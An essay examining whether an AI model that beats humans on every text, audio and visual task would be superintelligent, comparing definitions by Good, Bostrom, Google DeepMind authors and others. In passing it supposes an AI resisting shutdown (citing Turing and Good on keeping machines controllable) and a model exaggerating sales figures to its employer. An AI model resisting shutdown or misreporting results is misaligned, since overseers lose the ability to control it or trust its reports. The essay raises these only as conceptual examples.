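# Would an AI Model That Surpasses Humans on Every Text, Audio and Visual Task Be Superintelligent?

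## The question and the words it depends on

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Writers on artificial intelligence usually mean a machine, which they call an artificial superintelligence (ASI). They have no agreed test for telling a superintelligence from a machine that is merely very good, so it is hard to say whether a particular machine counts.

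The question concerns a single hypothetical AI model that outperforms humans on every task whose inputs and outputs are text, sound, images or video. A task here is a piece of work with an input, an output and some way to judge the result, such as translating a contract or diagnosing an illness from a scan and a recorded conversation with the patient. A task may last seconds or years. The model may be useless at anything that needs a body, such as laying bricks, turning a patient in bed or tasting whether a sauce needs salt.

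The description doesn't specify which humans the model surpasses. Most adults cannot translate a contract at all, so beating the median adult at it is a small feat compared with beating the best translator alive. Beating a team of translators with a month to work would be harder still. Unless a writer specifies another comparison group, it is most useful to assume that the model beats the best individual at each task, because anyone who still denies that it is superintelligent then needs a reason other than weak human competition.

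### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His definition is still used, although he was wrong in thinking that people would more likely than not build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

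Much of the argument for an intelligence explosion applies to the hypothetical model. A machine design consists of drawings, specifications and code, all of which are text or images, so the model would beat human engineers at producing one. It is less clear that an explosion would follow, because people would still have to request the design and build the machine.

People disagreed about whether extreme ability would make a machine independent well before anyone had built a machine that raised the question. Good did not think that ability settled how a machine would behave. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. In Good (1962), the machines that make useful political and economic suggestions are the ones that people have properly "motivated". Good (1965) set a similar condition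 when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted that sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and replied that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). A superintelligence is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denied that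 they are intellects and pointed out that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In *FAQ*, an August 1998 online post, Bostrom replaced "much smarter" with "greatly outperforms". This small change shifts the emphasis from what the intellect is like to how well it performs. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he settled on the wording that people now cite most, an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through the book online, admitted that this wording was vague and promised that it would become clearer later.

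Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence leaves out the list of fields in his 1998 definition. It also leaves out "the best", so the comparison is with "humans" in general. Bostrom probably did not mean the average person, though. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his formulations, which compares superintelligence with the best current human minds.

The book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading group discussed in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together, and a quality superintelligence thinks better. The collective kind is in slight tension with the 1998 remarks on companies, although no existing company comes near the level Bostrom had in mind.

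### What the question changes

The hypothetical model looks like an instance of these definitions until one compares the wording piece by piece.

| Wording | What kind of thing | By how much | At what | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | machine | "far surpass" | all intellectual activities | the cleverest person |
| Bostrom, 1998 | intellect | "much smarter" | practically every field | the best human brains |
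| Bostrom, 2014 | intellect | "greatly exceeds" | virtually all domains of interest | humans |
| The question | model | surpasses | every task in text, sound or images | humans |

The question has "surpasses" where Bostrom's definition of superintelligence has "greatly exceeds". A model that makes one fewer mistake per thousand pages than the best human translator surpasses her, but few people would say that it greatly exceeds her. If the hypothetical model had only that small an advantage on every task, it would fit the question but arguably miss Bostrom's definition in every domain. Bostrom put no number on "greatly", so his definition doesn't settle how large the advantage must be.

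Replacing "all domains" with three kinds of input and output makes the standard stricter in one way and looser in another. The hypothetical model surpasses humans on every task within text, audio and images, whereas Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Outside those three, the model may have no abilities. How much that matters depends on how much thinking relies on other kinds of input and output. Bostrom's 2014 definition concerns cognitive performance, so a bricklayer's strength doesn't count. But a surgeon who judges by feel how hard she can pull on a piece of tissue is doing cognitive work, and a model that receives no touch signal cannot compete with her. Of the fields on the 1998 list, scientific creativity and general wisdom are exercised mostly through words and pictures. Social skills are too on a video call, but less so in person. The narrowing seems to matter fairly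 little under the 2014 wording, because "virtually all" allows some exceptions. It will matter much more to someone who thinks that intelligence grows out of having a body.

That shift also replaces domains with tasks. Law is a domain, and drafting a contract is a task. A system could beat every lawyer at every one-hour piece of legal work and still be very bad at managing a case through six years of appeals. If the six-year case is itself a task, as the definition above allows, then a system that surpasses humans on every task must surpass them on that case too. A reader who thinks of exam questions when they see "task" will imagine a much weaker machine than the one in the question.

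Lastly, the question replaces Bostrom's "intellect" with "model". In engineering, a model is a very large mathematical function that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training fixes the numbers that make up the function. When someone types a question, the computer runs the function, produces an answer and stops computing. Bostrom left the hardware open, so being software does not disqualify the model. The hypothetical model also passes the test that the scientific community failed, because anyone can talk to it in real time. It is harder to say whether something that computes only when it receives an input should be called an "intellect", and Bostrom did not address this in either definition.

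Existing AI systems tend to have jagged abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, defends the view that surprising errors do not by themselves disprove general intelligence. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, with no single scale on which to rank it. That dispute does not need to be settled for the hypothetical model, which by definition never falls below human level on text, audio or visual tasks. Its lead over humans could still be uneven, for example large in proofs and small in jokes.

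The hypothetical model might also be called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, which would place it a step below superintelligence, but it is often used much more loosely. In *Superhuman?*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, AGI can mean anything from a "superhuman machine god" to "a machine that can do any task better than a human". The second meaning nearly describes the hypothetical model, so two readers could agree on every fact about the model while one calls it AGI and the other calls it ASI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and finds that writers use terms such as "AGI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably.

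The definition matters because rules depend on it. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, whose drafters in the 1960s banned states from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could put nuclear weapons into space on a path that was not, strictly speaking, an orbit. The drafters had chosen a term to stand in for what they cared about, but it didn't cover the Soviet system.

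### A product launch, planned and then run

Several more terms need defining, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a kettle company asks the hypothetical model to plan a product launch, giving it a brief with the product, the budget and the date. The model returns a plan with a price, a list of shops to approach, a calendar and draft advertisements. Suppose also that experienced marketers prefer this plan to those of the best human planners. A system that only answers what people ask it, as the model does here, is called an oracle.

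Then the company asks the model to run the launch. The job now takes four months and includes writing to the shops, buying advertising space, taking calls from journalists, noticing in week six that the factory is late, and moving the date. Every message is still text, sound or images. But the model on its own stops after each output, so the company needs a scaffold, meaning ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold gives the model a record of how things stand, and the model produces an output, such as an instruction to email a particular retailer. The scaffold sends the email, adds the reply to the record and gives the updated record back to the model for its next turn.

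The model and its scaffold together now make up an agent, which is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what happens. Read broadly, this definition includes a thermostat. People who think a superintelligence must be an agent have in mind a much more capable system, one that can pursue many different goals despite unforeseen problems. It is also a little unclear whether the agent in the example is the model alone or the model with its scaffold, which matters because the question is about a model.

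Autonomy is how much a system does without a human directing or approving each step. The marketing director might read and approve every email before it goes out, or she might hand over the budget and check in on Fridays. The model and its skill are the same in both cases, and only its autonomy differs. One can't infer much about ability from autonomy, because how closely a company supervises a system may depend more on the company's caution than on the system's skill.

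Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and gives it what it needs. To find out whether the model can run a launch, the company has to give it an email account, money and time, because a failure caused by a missing email account would be little evidence of what the model can do. Disposition is what a system tends to do when nothing forces the choice. If the company asks only for a plan, the system might stop there or start writing to shops anyway. If early sales come in below forecast, it might report the figure accurately or exaggerate it. It is able to do either in each case, and a perfect score for planning doesn't show which it would do.

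*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a theoretical defence of separating ability from goals. Its orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very clever system and a fairly dim one could each have almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a system's skill at a task does not determine what it is trying to achieve by doing it. However, the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals a model is likely to have after a company trains it on human writing. Ability and goals might still turn out to be closely linked in practice.

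"Surpasses humans on every task" is, on its face, a claim about capability. People who accept the claim for the sake of argument give three main answers to whether the model would be superintelligent. The first is that breadth is enough, so a system that beats the best human at planning launches, and at everything else in text, sound and images, is already superintelligent. The second is that the margin must be larger, so a launch plan slightly better than the best marketing director's is good but not a sign of superintelligence. The third is that a superintelligence must be an agent, so running the launch for four months matters far more than writing the plan.

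Doubters also tend to name particular capacities that the model would lack. One is forming its own goals, as when someone at the kettle company decides that it should make toasters instead. Another is resisting shutdown. In a 1951 passage that Wilks quotes, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", and a machine that could prevent this strikes many people as a different sort of thing. The last is making friends. Turing's 1950 list of things that people said no machine would ever do included being friendly.

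All three rest on a suspicion that good results are the wrong kind of evidence. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that humans have intentions, needs and goals and evolved to survive and to live with one another, so treating a high test score as a sign of growing human-likeness is a category error, like crediting a calculator with understanding mathematics. That may well be so, but Bostrom never required a superintelligence to resemble a human. The objection counts against the hypothetical model only if surpassing humans includes forming goals, resisting shutdown or making friends. Each of these can also mean either a capability or a disposition, and the verdict may depend on which is meant. For example, a model might be able to keep up a friendship better than any person when asked to, but never start one on its own.

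## The case that surpassing humans on every task is enough

The simplest argument for calling the hypothetical model superintelligent is that people judge one another's intelligence by performance. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant is clever looks at what she has done, talks to her and perhaps sets her a problem, without examining her brain. If performance is good evidence of intelligence in a person, it should be good evidence in a machine too. The model performs better than the best person on every text, audio and visual task, so it is more intelligent than any person, at least across that range. It may lack consciousness, wishes and a body, and these may be very important, but lacking them doesn't make it less intelligent.

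The argument is stronger because human excellence is narrow. The best contract lawyer alive is not also the best radiologist and the best composer, so someone who equalled the top specialist in every field would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Some work also needs several specialisms at once. A thousand specialisms make 499,500 pairs, and for most of those pairs there is probably nobody at the top of both. A model with a slight lead over the best individual in each field could therefore have a large lead on work that combines fields. The argument doesn't require a small improvement in a single field, such as one fewer mistake per thousand pages, to be impressive.

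### The grid in *Levels of AGI*

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, turned this way of judging machines into a classification scheme. The eight researchers, all at Google DeepMind, compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, one of which is to judge a system by its capabilities rather than its internal processes. They argue that nobody could apply a definition that required consciousness, because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. They also think a machine's effects on the world depend more on what it can do than on whether it "thinks". They allow, though, that research into the inner workings of models might one day make these processes measurable.

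Their grid rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill. A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, although it may do much better on some.

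| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which checks spelling and grammar | none |
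| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The examples in the last column date from September 2023, so they don't reflect current systems. Morris and colleagues label the general cell at Level 5 "artificial superintelligence."

The hypothetical model belongs in the grid's superintelligence cell. Text, sound and images cover nearly all non-physical work, and the grid requires only most of it. Much of the metacognitive requirement, which looks harder to meet, can be tested with ordinary tasks. A tester could write out the rules of an unfamiliar card game and see how well the model plays after ten hands. Morris and colleagues also want tests of whether a system knows when to ask for help and can tell what other people believe, and a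 tester could run both in a conversation.

Level 5 requires no particular margin. A system slightly better than the best human outperforms 100% of humans, so the standard is easier to meet than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might have skills no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, but they offer these as possibilities, so a model without them could still qualify.

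The placement depends on which humans the model is compared with. It would be Level 1 if "surpasses humans" meant only doing somewhat better than people without the relevant skill, and Level 2 if it meant beating the median skilled adult. A document on the website of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, explicitly uses skilled humans as the comparison group, citing the grid for a superintelligence "more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans".

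The paper has a separate scale for autonomy. At Level 0 a person does everything, and at Level 1 the AI is a tool for small sub-tasks. At Level 2 it is a "consultant", which does substantial work but only when a person invokes it. At Level 3 it is a collaborator, and at Level 4 it is an "expert" that leads the work while a person gives guidance. The system is fully autonomous only at Level 5, "agent". The hypothetical model is a consultant when the kettle company asks it for a launch plan, and closer to an expert when it runs the launch and the marketing director comments on its progress. It is in the superintelligence cell in both cases. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't oblige anyone to choose it. They add that people may want no AI at all in some settings, such as a classroom or an exam.

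This answers the view that an oracle can't be superintelligent, but it does so partly by putting autonomy on its own scale and so assuming that it is separate from intelligence. Someone who thinks that intelligence partly consists in pursuing goals would not have separated the two.

Narrow systems give some independent support for leaving wishes out of the definition of superintelligence. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes, and people call it that even though it has no wishes. Suppose engineers kept adding skills to such a system until it covered everything a person can do in text, sound and images. It would be strange if wishes were irrelevant to each skill but necessary for the whole collection. A critic can answer that general intelligence is more than a collection of skills, because something has to decide which skill a problem calls for. But that decision is also a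 task. A tester can describe a messy situation in writing and ask what to do about it, and by definition the hypothetical model would answer better than any person.

Morris and colleagues classify systems by their potential, whether or not they are deployed, so a superintelligence could sit unused on a company's server. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) restates their levels and points out that a general technology changes a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and prompts further inventions.

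### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues applied the argument from performance to existing systems. They concluded that today's large language models already have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can still recognise clear cases, such as a human, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic.

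Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the comment's three tiers of evidence. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study at the same university in March 2025, people in a Turing test judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues claim that the best models meet the first two tiers. They don't think general intelligence requires the third, because very few people would meet it.

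Chen and colleagues do not claim that current models are superintelligent. Chen, the lead author, complains that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on their comment, finds a similar slip in the comment itself, which starts out discussing general intelligence and then switches to the term AGI. Using the comment to argue that the hypothetical model is superintelligent therefore takes an extra premise, that superintelligence is a greater degree of general intelligence. If that is right, results that surpass those of the greatest scientists should establish superintelligence just as expert results establish general intelligence. The hypothetical model would probably reach the superhuman tier, since a person can develop a revolutionary theory from published data and write it up entirely in words, equations and diagrams. It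 would still need people to run new laboratory experiments.

Chen and colleagues concede that present models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They think an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would be intelligent. They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio.

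Philosophers criticized both answers in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Will Conner finds it plausible that general intelligence requires three abilities: carrying knowledge from one field to another, forming new goals in new situations, and pursuing those goals adaptively. The oracle example doesn't show that he is wrong, because anyone who shares his view will deny that the oracle is *generally* intelligent, however good its answers are. Conner makes the same objection about the alien, which he says might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

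The hypothetical model gives a defender stronger evidence than Chen and colleagues had. Running a four-month launch tests whether a system can carry knowledge between fields and adapt when the factory is late, and the model does this better than any person. Of Conner's three abilities, only forming new goals remains in dispute.

Daniel Story, in the same discussion, noticed that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, they call that requirement a bias towards humans. Someone defending the hypothetical model can avoid the problem by saying openly, as Morris and colleagues do, that the standard covers only non-physical tasks. The drawback is that "every task" then means only every non-physical task.

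### Whether good output is the right evidence

In *AI and the human mind*, a 2026 letter to Nature, Alfredo Vannacci objects to treating minds and language models as two black boxes that can be judged by their outputs, a symmetry he calls "fictitious". He argues that intelligence is the best available explanation of what people do because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) through statistical optimisation. In his view, this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer account in Italian, he answers the objection that these models are too complicated for anyone to follow by saying that a system can be complex without being mysterious.

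But knowing what engineers trained a model to do is different from knowing how the model does it. The description "it predicts the next token" applies equally to a model that writes a valid proof and to one that writes nonsense, so it can't explain why the proof is valid. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Under Vannacci's rule, more awkwardly, we would no longer be justified in calling people intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do in terms of cells and chemistry. Yet people would be exactly as clever as before. Vannacci could reply that humans are a special case because we formed the concept of intelligence by looking at ourselves. But then his objection to language models is that they aren't human, and the fact that engineers know the mechanism adds little. He does say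 that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, given evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. But it is hard to see how any machine, including the hypothetical model, could provide that evidence, since its mechanism produces everything it does.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote another letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), and set out their argument at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, isolate narrow skills, and that companies train models to pass them. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but this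 doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often agreed with human evaluators about which news sources were reliable, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

These examples give good reason to doubt that a high score on one test shows general ability, but much less reason to doubt the hypothetical model's ability. Anyone who doubts the pigeons' understanding can set them a different problem involving people and watch them fail. The news study also found a difference in output, since a tester can score the skill of knowing when to withhold judgement. In both cases the hidden difference in process leads to worse performance on some task, but the hypothetical model surpasses humans on every text, audio and visual task. Quattrociocchi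 and colleagues also list weaknesses of the systems of early 2026, including trouble with long chains of reasoning and a heavy dependence on people to set up and check the work. A system that really has those weaknesses isn't the hypothetical model.

Under the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin made an objection that would apply even to a model that performed perfectly. Imagine a look-up table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message or conversation so far. It could handle any task that arrives through a keyboard, but Maudlin says that nobody would call it intelligent, and that only the people who wrote it were. He thinks we can reasonably infer other humans' intelligence from their behaviour because we know that a human brain produced it. Similarly, a shopper who recognises fruit at a glance should stop trusting her eyes if she learns that someone has stocked the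 shop with fakes.

The lookup table is physically impossible. A keyboard with 100 characters allows 10^100 messages of fifty characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it is beside the point, because the table only has to show that good output is possible without intelligence. He seems right, so performance can't be what intelligence *is*. It can still be very strong evidence of intelligence, because any machine that really existed and did everything better than people would have to work out its replies instead of looking them up. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the claim Chen and colleagues dispute.

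The table's origin also needs explaining, because ordinary human ability couldn't have produced replies that beat the best human's on every task. Large teams may have worked on each entry for centuries, or a superintelligence may have written the table. Either way, something very capable produced the answers, and the only question is where that capability lies.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that the Nature comment depends on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in connecting a creature's inputs, its other mental states and its behaviour. But a functionalist doesn't have to accept that the look-up table is intelligent, because the table has no inner states that play those roles. The view that behaviour is all there is to intelligence is closer to behaviourism. The rule in *Levels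 of AGI* to ignore processes works well for measuring systems, and a defender of the hypothetical model is better off using it only for measurement. She can then say that the model's performance makes it superintelligent unless someone discovers that it works by a trick like the table.

### Who chooses the tasks

Someone could accept this argument about performance and still distrust whoever chose the tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI into five families according to what they count as an achievement, and adds a sceptical position that gives no yes-or-no answer. It then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under each family, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance family. The last column of the table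 below extends this test to the hypothetical model.

| Family | What counts | Are current systems AGI? (Aguilera Briones) | Is the hypothetical model AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | doing tasks as well as people or better | yes | yes |
| Economic | doing most paid work as well as people, and more cheaply | undecided | undecided |
| Capability grid | level reached for both depth and breadth | no | yes |
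| Psychometric | matching the range of abilities of a well-educated adult | no | yes |
| Skill acquisition | learning new tasks efficiently | no | probably |
| Sceptical | nothing | refuses to say | refuses to say |

Most of the disagreement between definitions of AGI disappears if a model surpasses humans on every text, audio and visual task. It's still unclear whether the model would meet the economic definition, because a lot of paid work is physical and we don't know how much the model costs to run. Whether it meets the skill-acquisition definition depends on whether the years of text engineers trained it on count against it. Chen and colleagues think they shouldn't, since a chess master who took ten years to get that good plays as well as one who took a single year. Meeting these definitions of AGI doesn't establish superintelligence, though, and only the capability grid has a category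 for it.

Aguilera Briones has some sympathy for the performance family. He says that if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, demanding further proof of generality can look like metaphysics getting in the way of a practical fact. But he objects that performance on a set of tasks "is only as general as the task set", and the person making the claim chooses the set. Someone who wants a model to count as AGI can pick the tasks it does well and later drop the ones it fails. He gives the family low marks for generality, for specifying which humans it means and for specifying whether the system must act autonomously. The marks are his alone, and he says others still need to apply the method independently.

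A defender of the hypothetical model can answer all three complaints. Nobody has selected the tasks, because the set includes every one. She can compare the model with the best individual at each task, to make clear which humans she means. She can also state that answering on request is enough. That would satisfy Aguilera Briones, who asks only that a definition take a clear position on autonomy.

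However, "every task" makes it harder to meet a fourth requirement, that competent people should be able to test the claim and agree on the result. No one can run every task, so testers have to choose a sample. Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare models with people reliably, and proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities to fill the gaps. These problems make it hard to know whether a particular system matches the hypothetical model, but they aren't a reason to deny that a system that did match would be superintelligent.

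Someone claiming that a model surpasses humans could also choose the judges. Experienced marketers may prefer the model's launch plan even though a human's plan leads to more sales. The choice of judge hardly matters for a proof or a working program, but it matters a great deal for a eulogy or a legal strategy, where a model that wins with one panel might lose with another. A defender of the claim could fairly require the model to win with any panel of competent judges, but that would make the claim considerably harder to satisfy.

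Taken literally, "every" also causes trouble. Some tasks are judged partly by who the author is, such as telling a true story about one's own childhood, or writing a poem that readers treasure because a bereaved father wrote it. No model can beat people at these. If such tasks count, no model could fit the hypothetical description, and if the defender excludes them, she is again choosing which tasks count, though not to make the model look better. The easiest solution is to require only nearly every task, and neither Bostrom nor Morris and colleagues asked for more than that.

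## The case that superintelligence needs a much larger margin over humans

Someone can agree that the hypothetical model does nearly everything in text, sound and images better than anyone alive and still think "superintelligent" is too strong a word for it. On this view, the model is an extraordinary expert in every field at once, but a superintelligence would have to be far more capable than that.

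The main reason is that groups of people routinely outperform individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the examples of a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one person in it, and a trivia team, which might answer more questions than any of its members could. Similarly, a company can design a whole smartphone even though no single engineer could design every part. Few people would call the company superintelligent, so it seems odd to call a machine superintelligent when it has only outperformed the engineer.

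A narrow lead could also be lost easily. If the model makes one fewer mistake per thousand pages than the best translator, she might overtake it next year with more practice or better software. If superintelligence required only a narrow lead on every task, the model would then stop being superintelligent without having changed, which would be strange.

Neither reason determines how large the margin should be. Writers who want a larger one have measured it by the size of the human group a machine can beat, the machine's speed, how much better it thinks, and how rare its ability would be among people.

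### Beating tens of thousands of experts

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, did. They use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while an ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The paper takes the idea of a continuous scale of intelligence from a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, but doesn't place AGI or ASI at an exact point on it.

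Groups often do worse than individuals. A committee of 20,000 poets would probably write a worse sonnet than its best member would alone. Genewein and colleagues therefore define a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. So an ASI has to beat the best poet at sonnets and the best possible aircraft company at designing aircraft. They chose this high bar partly for convenience. One AI system may consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel, and a bar above both individuals and groups avoids the hard question of which one such a system is.

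They also say, as an illustration, that an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A group that size is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

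The year matters because people can do more with textbooks and computers than without them, so the standard for "better than humans" changes as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years would not be enough for their imagined experts to do this. Bostrom also fixes the baseline in time, comparing a collective superintelligence in his 2014 book with the human groups of the early twenty-first century. He remarks that by the standards of the Pleistocene, present-day humanity might already be approaching superintelligence.

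Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does with help from a large group of humans. This is a convenient way to measure a margin because nobody has to choose a number. Two advisers of similar ability usually do better together than apart, since each catches some of the other's mistakes. If the best experts in the world can't improve a system's work at all, the system is probably far ahead of them.

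They set this definition aside because they think it invites the common mistake of concluding that an ASI would make people obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, it would still take people to use it to produce things that people find useful and worthwhile. The kettle company illustrates a related difficulty. The model might produce a better launch plan with the marketing director's help than without it, but only because she has information that it lacks, such as that the owner hates orange packaging.

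In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues say that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They don't name this middle level because their report doesn't need a name for it. The hypothetical model is above it, since it beats the best expert at each task. The report is therefore weaker evidence against calling the model superintelligent than its headline definition suggests. The high bar suits a report about how AI might develop after AGI, and Genewein and colleagues never argue that a lower bar would be a mistake.

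*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay Keep the Future Human, uses similar levels with different names. Its "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks, without help, at or above the level of top experts. No human has that range, which is more like what a large group of top experts would have together. The chapter defines superintelligence as outperforming collective human expertise, and its suggested minimum is a large number of AGIs that coordinate well and run at 100 times human speed. The hypothetical model would be a full AGI by this definition if it could also work without supervision.

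### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine could outdo a group of experts by being faster, more numerous or better at thinking. Bostrom's book calls these forms speed, collective and quality superintelligence. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry based on the book, the smaller minds in a collective superintelligence must together vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* also requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

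The hypothetical model isn't guaranteed to have any of the three. Beating people at every task, including timed ones such as "translate this contract in five minutes," doesn't show that it does expert work much faster than an expert. Nobody can translate a long contract well in five minutes, so the model could win with a poor translation.

Quality is harder to judge. *Superintelligence 5* explains it by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. The hypothetical model, however, can surpass people on a problem that nobody can solve by getting slightly further than they do, without solving it. But it also has the best specialist's skill in every field at once, which would probably let it solve some problems that nobody else can. It probably has some advantage in quality, but its description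 doesn't imply a large one.

Bostrom also uses different comparisons for different forms of superintelligence. Speed and quality superintelligence are defined relative to one human mind, while a collective superintelligence has to outdo every existing group. A woman who thought and worked a thousand times faster than anyone else would do a thousand person-years of work in a year, and a company with 20,000 employees does 20,000. She would be a speed superintelligence, but the company isn't a superintelligence of any kind, even though it does twenty times as much work.

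Bostrom presumably treats speed and numbers differently because speed can do things that numbers can't. As *are corporations superintelligent* points out, no number of people working together will program an operating system in one minute. The reading group makes the same point about finding a fact on the internet. Someone ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A group also loses time to communication. Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

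In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) uses "AI+" for artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for intelligence far greater still. He suggests that AI++ should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He assumes that extra speed alone doesn't make a system more intelligent. For the sake of his argument, he also measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so the hypothetical model can't fail his test merely for lacking consciousness. The model seems to be AI+, at least within text, sound and images, but its description doesn't imply the much larger margin that AI++ requires.

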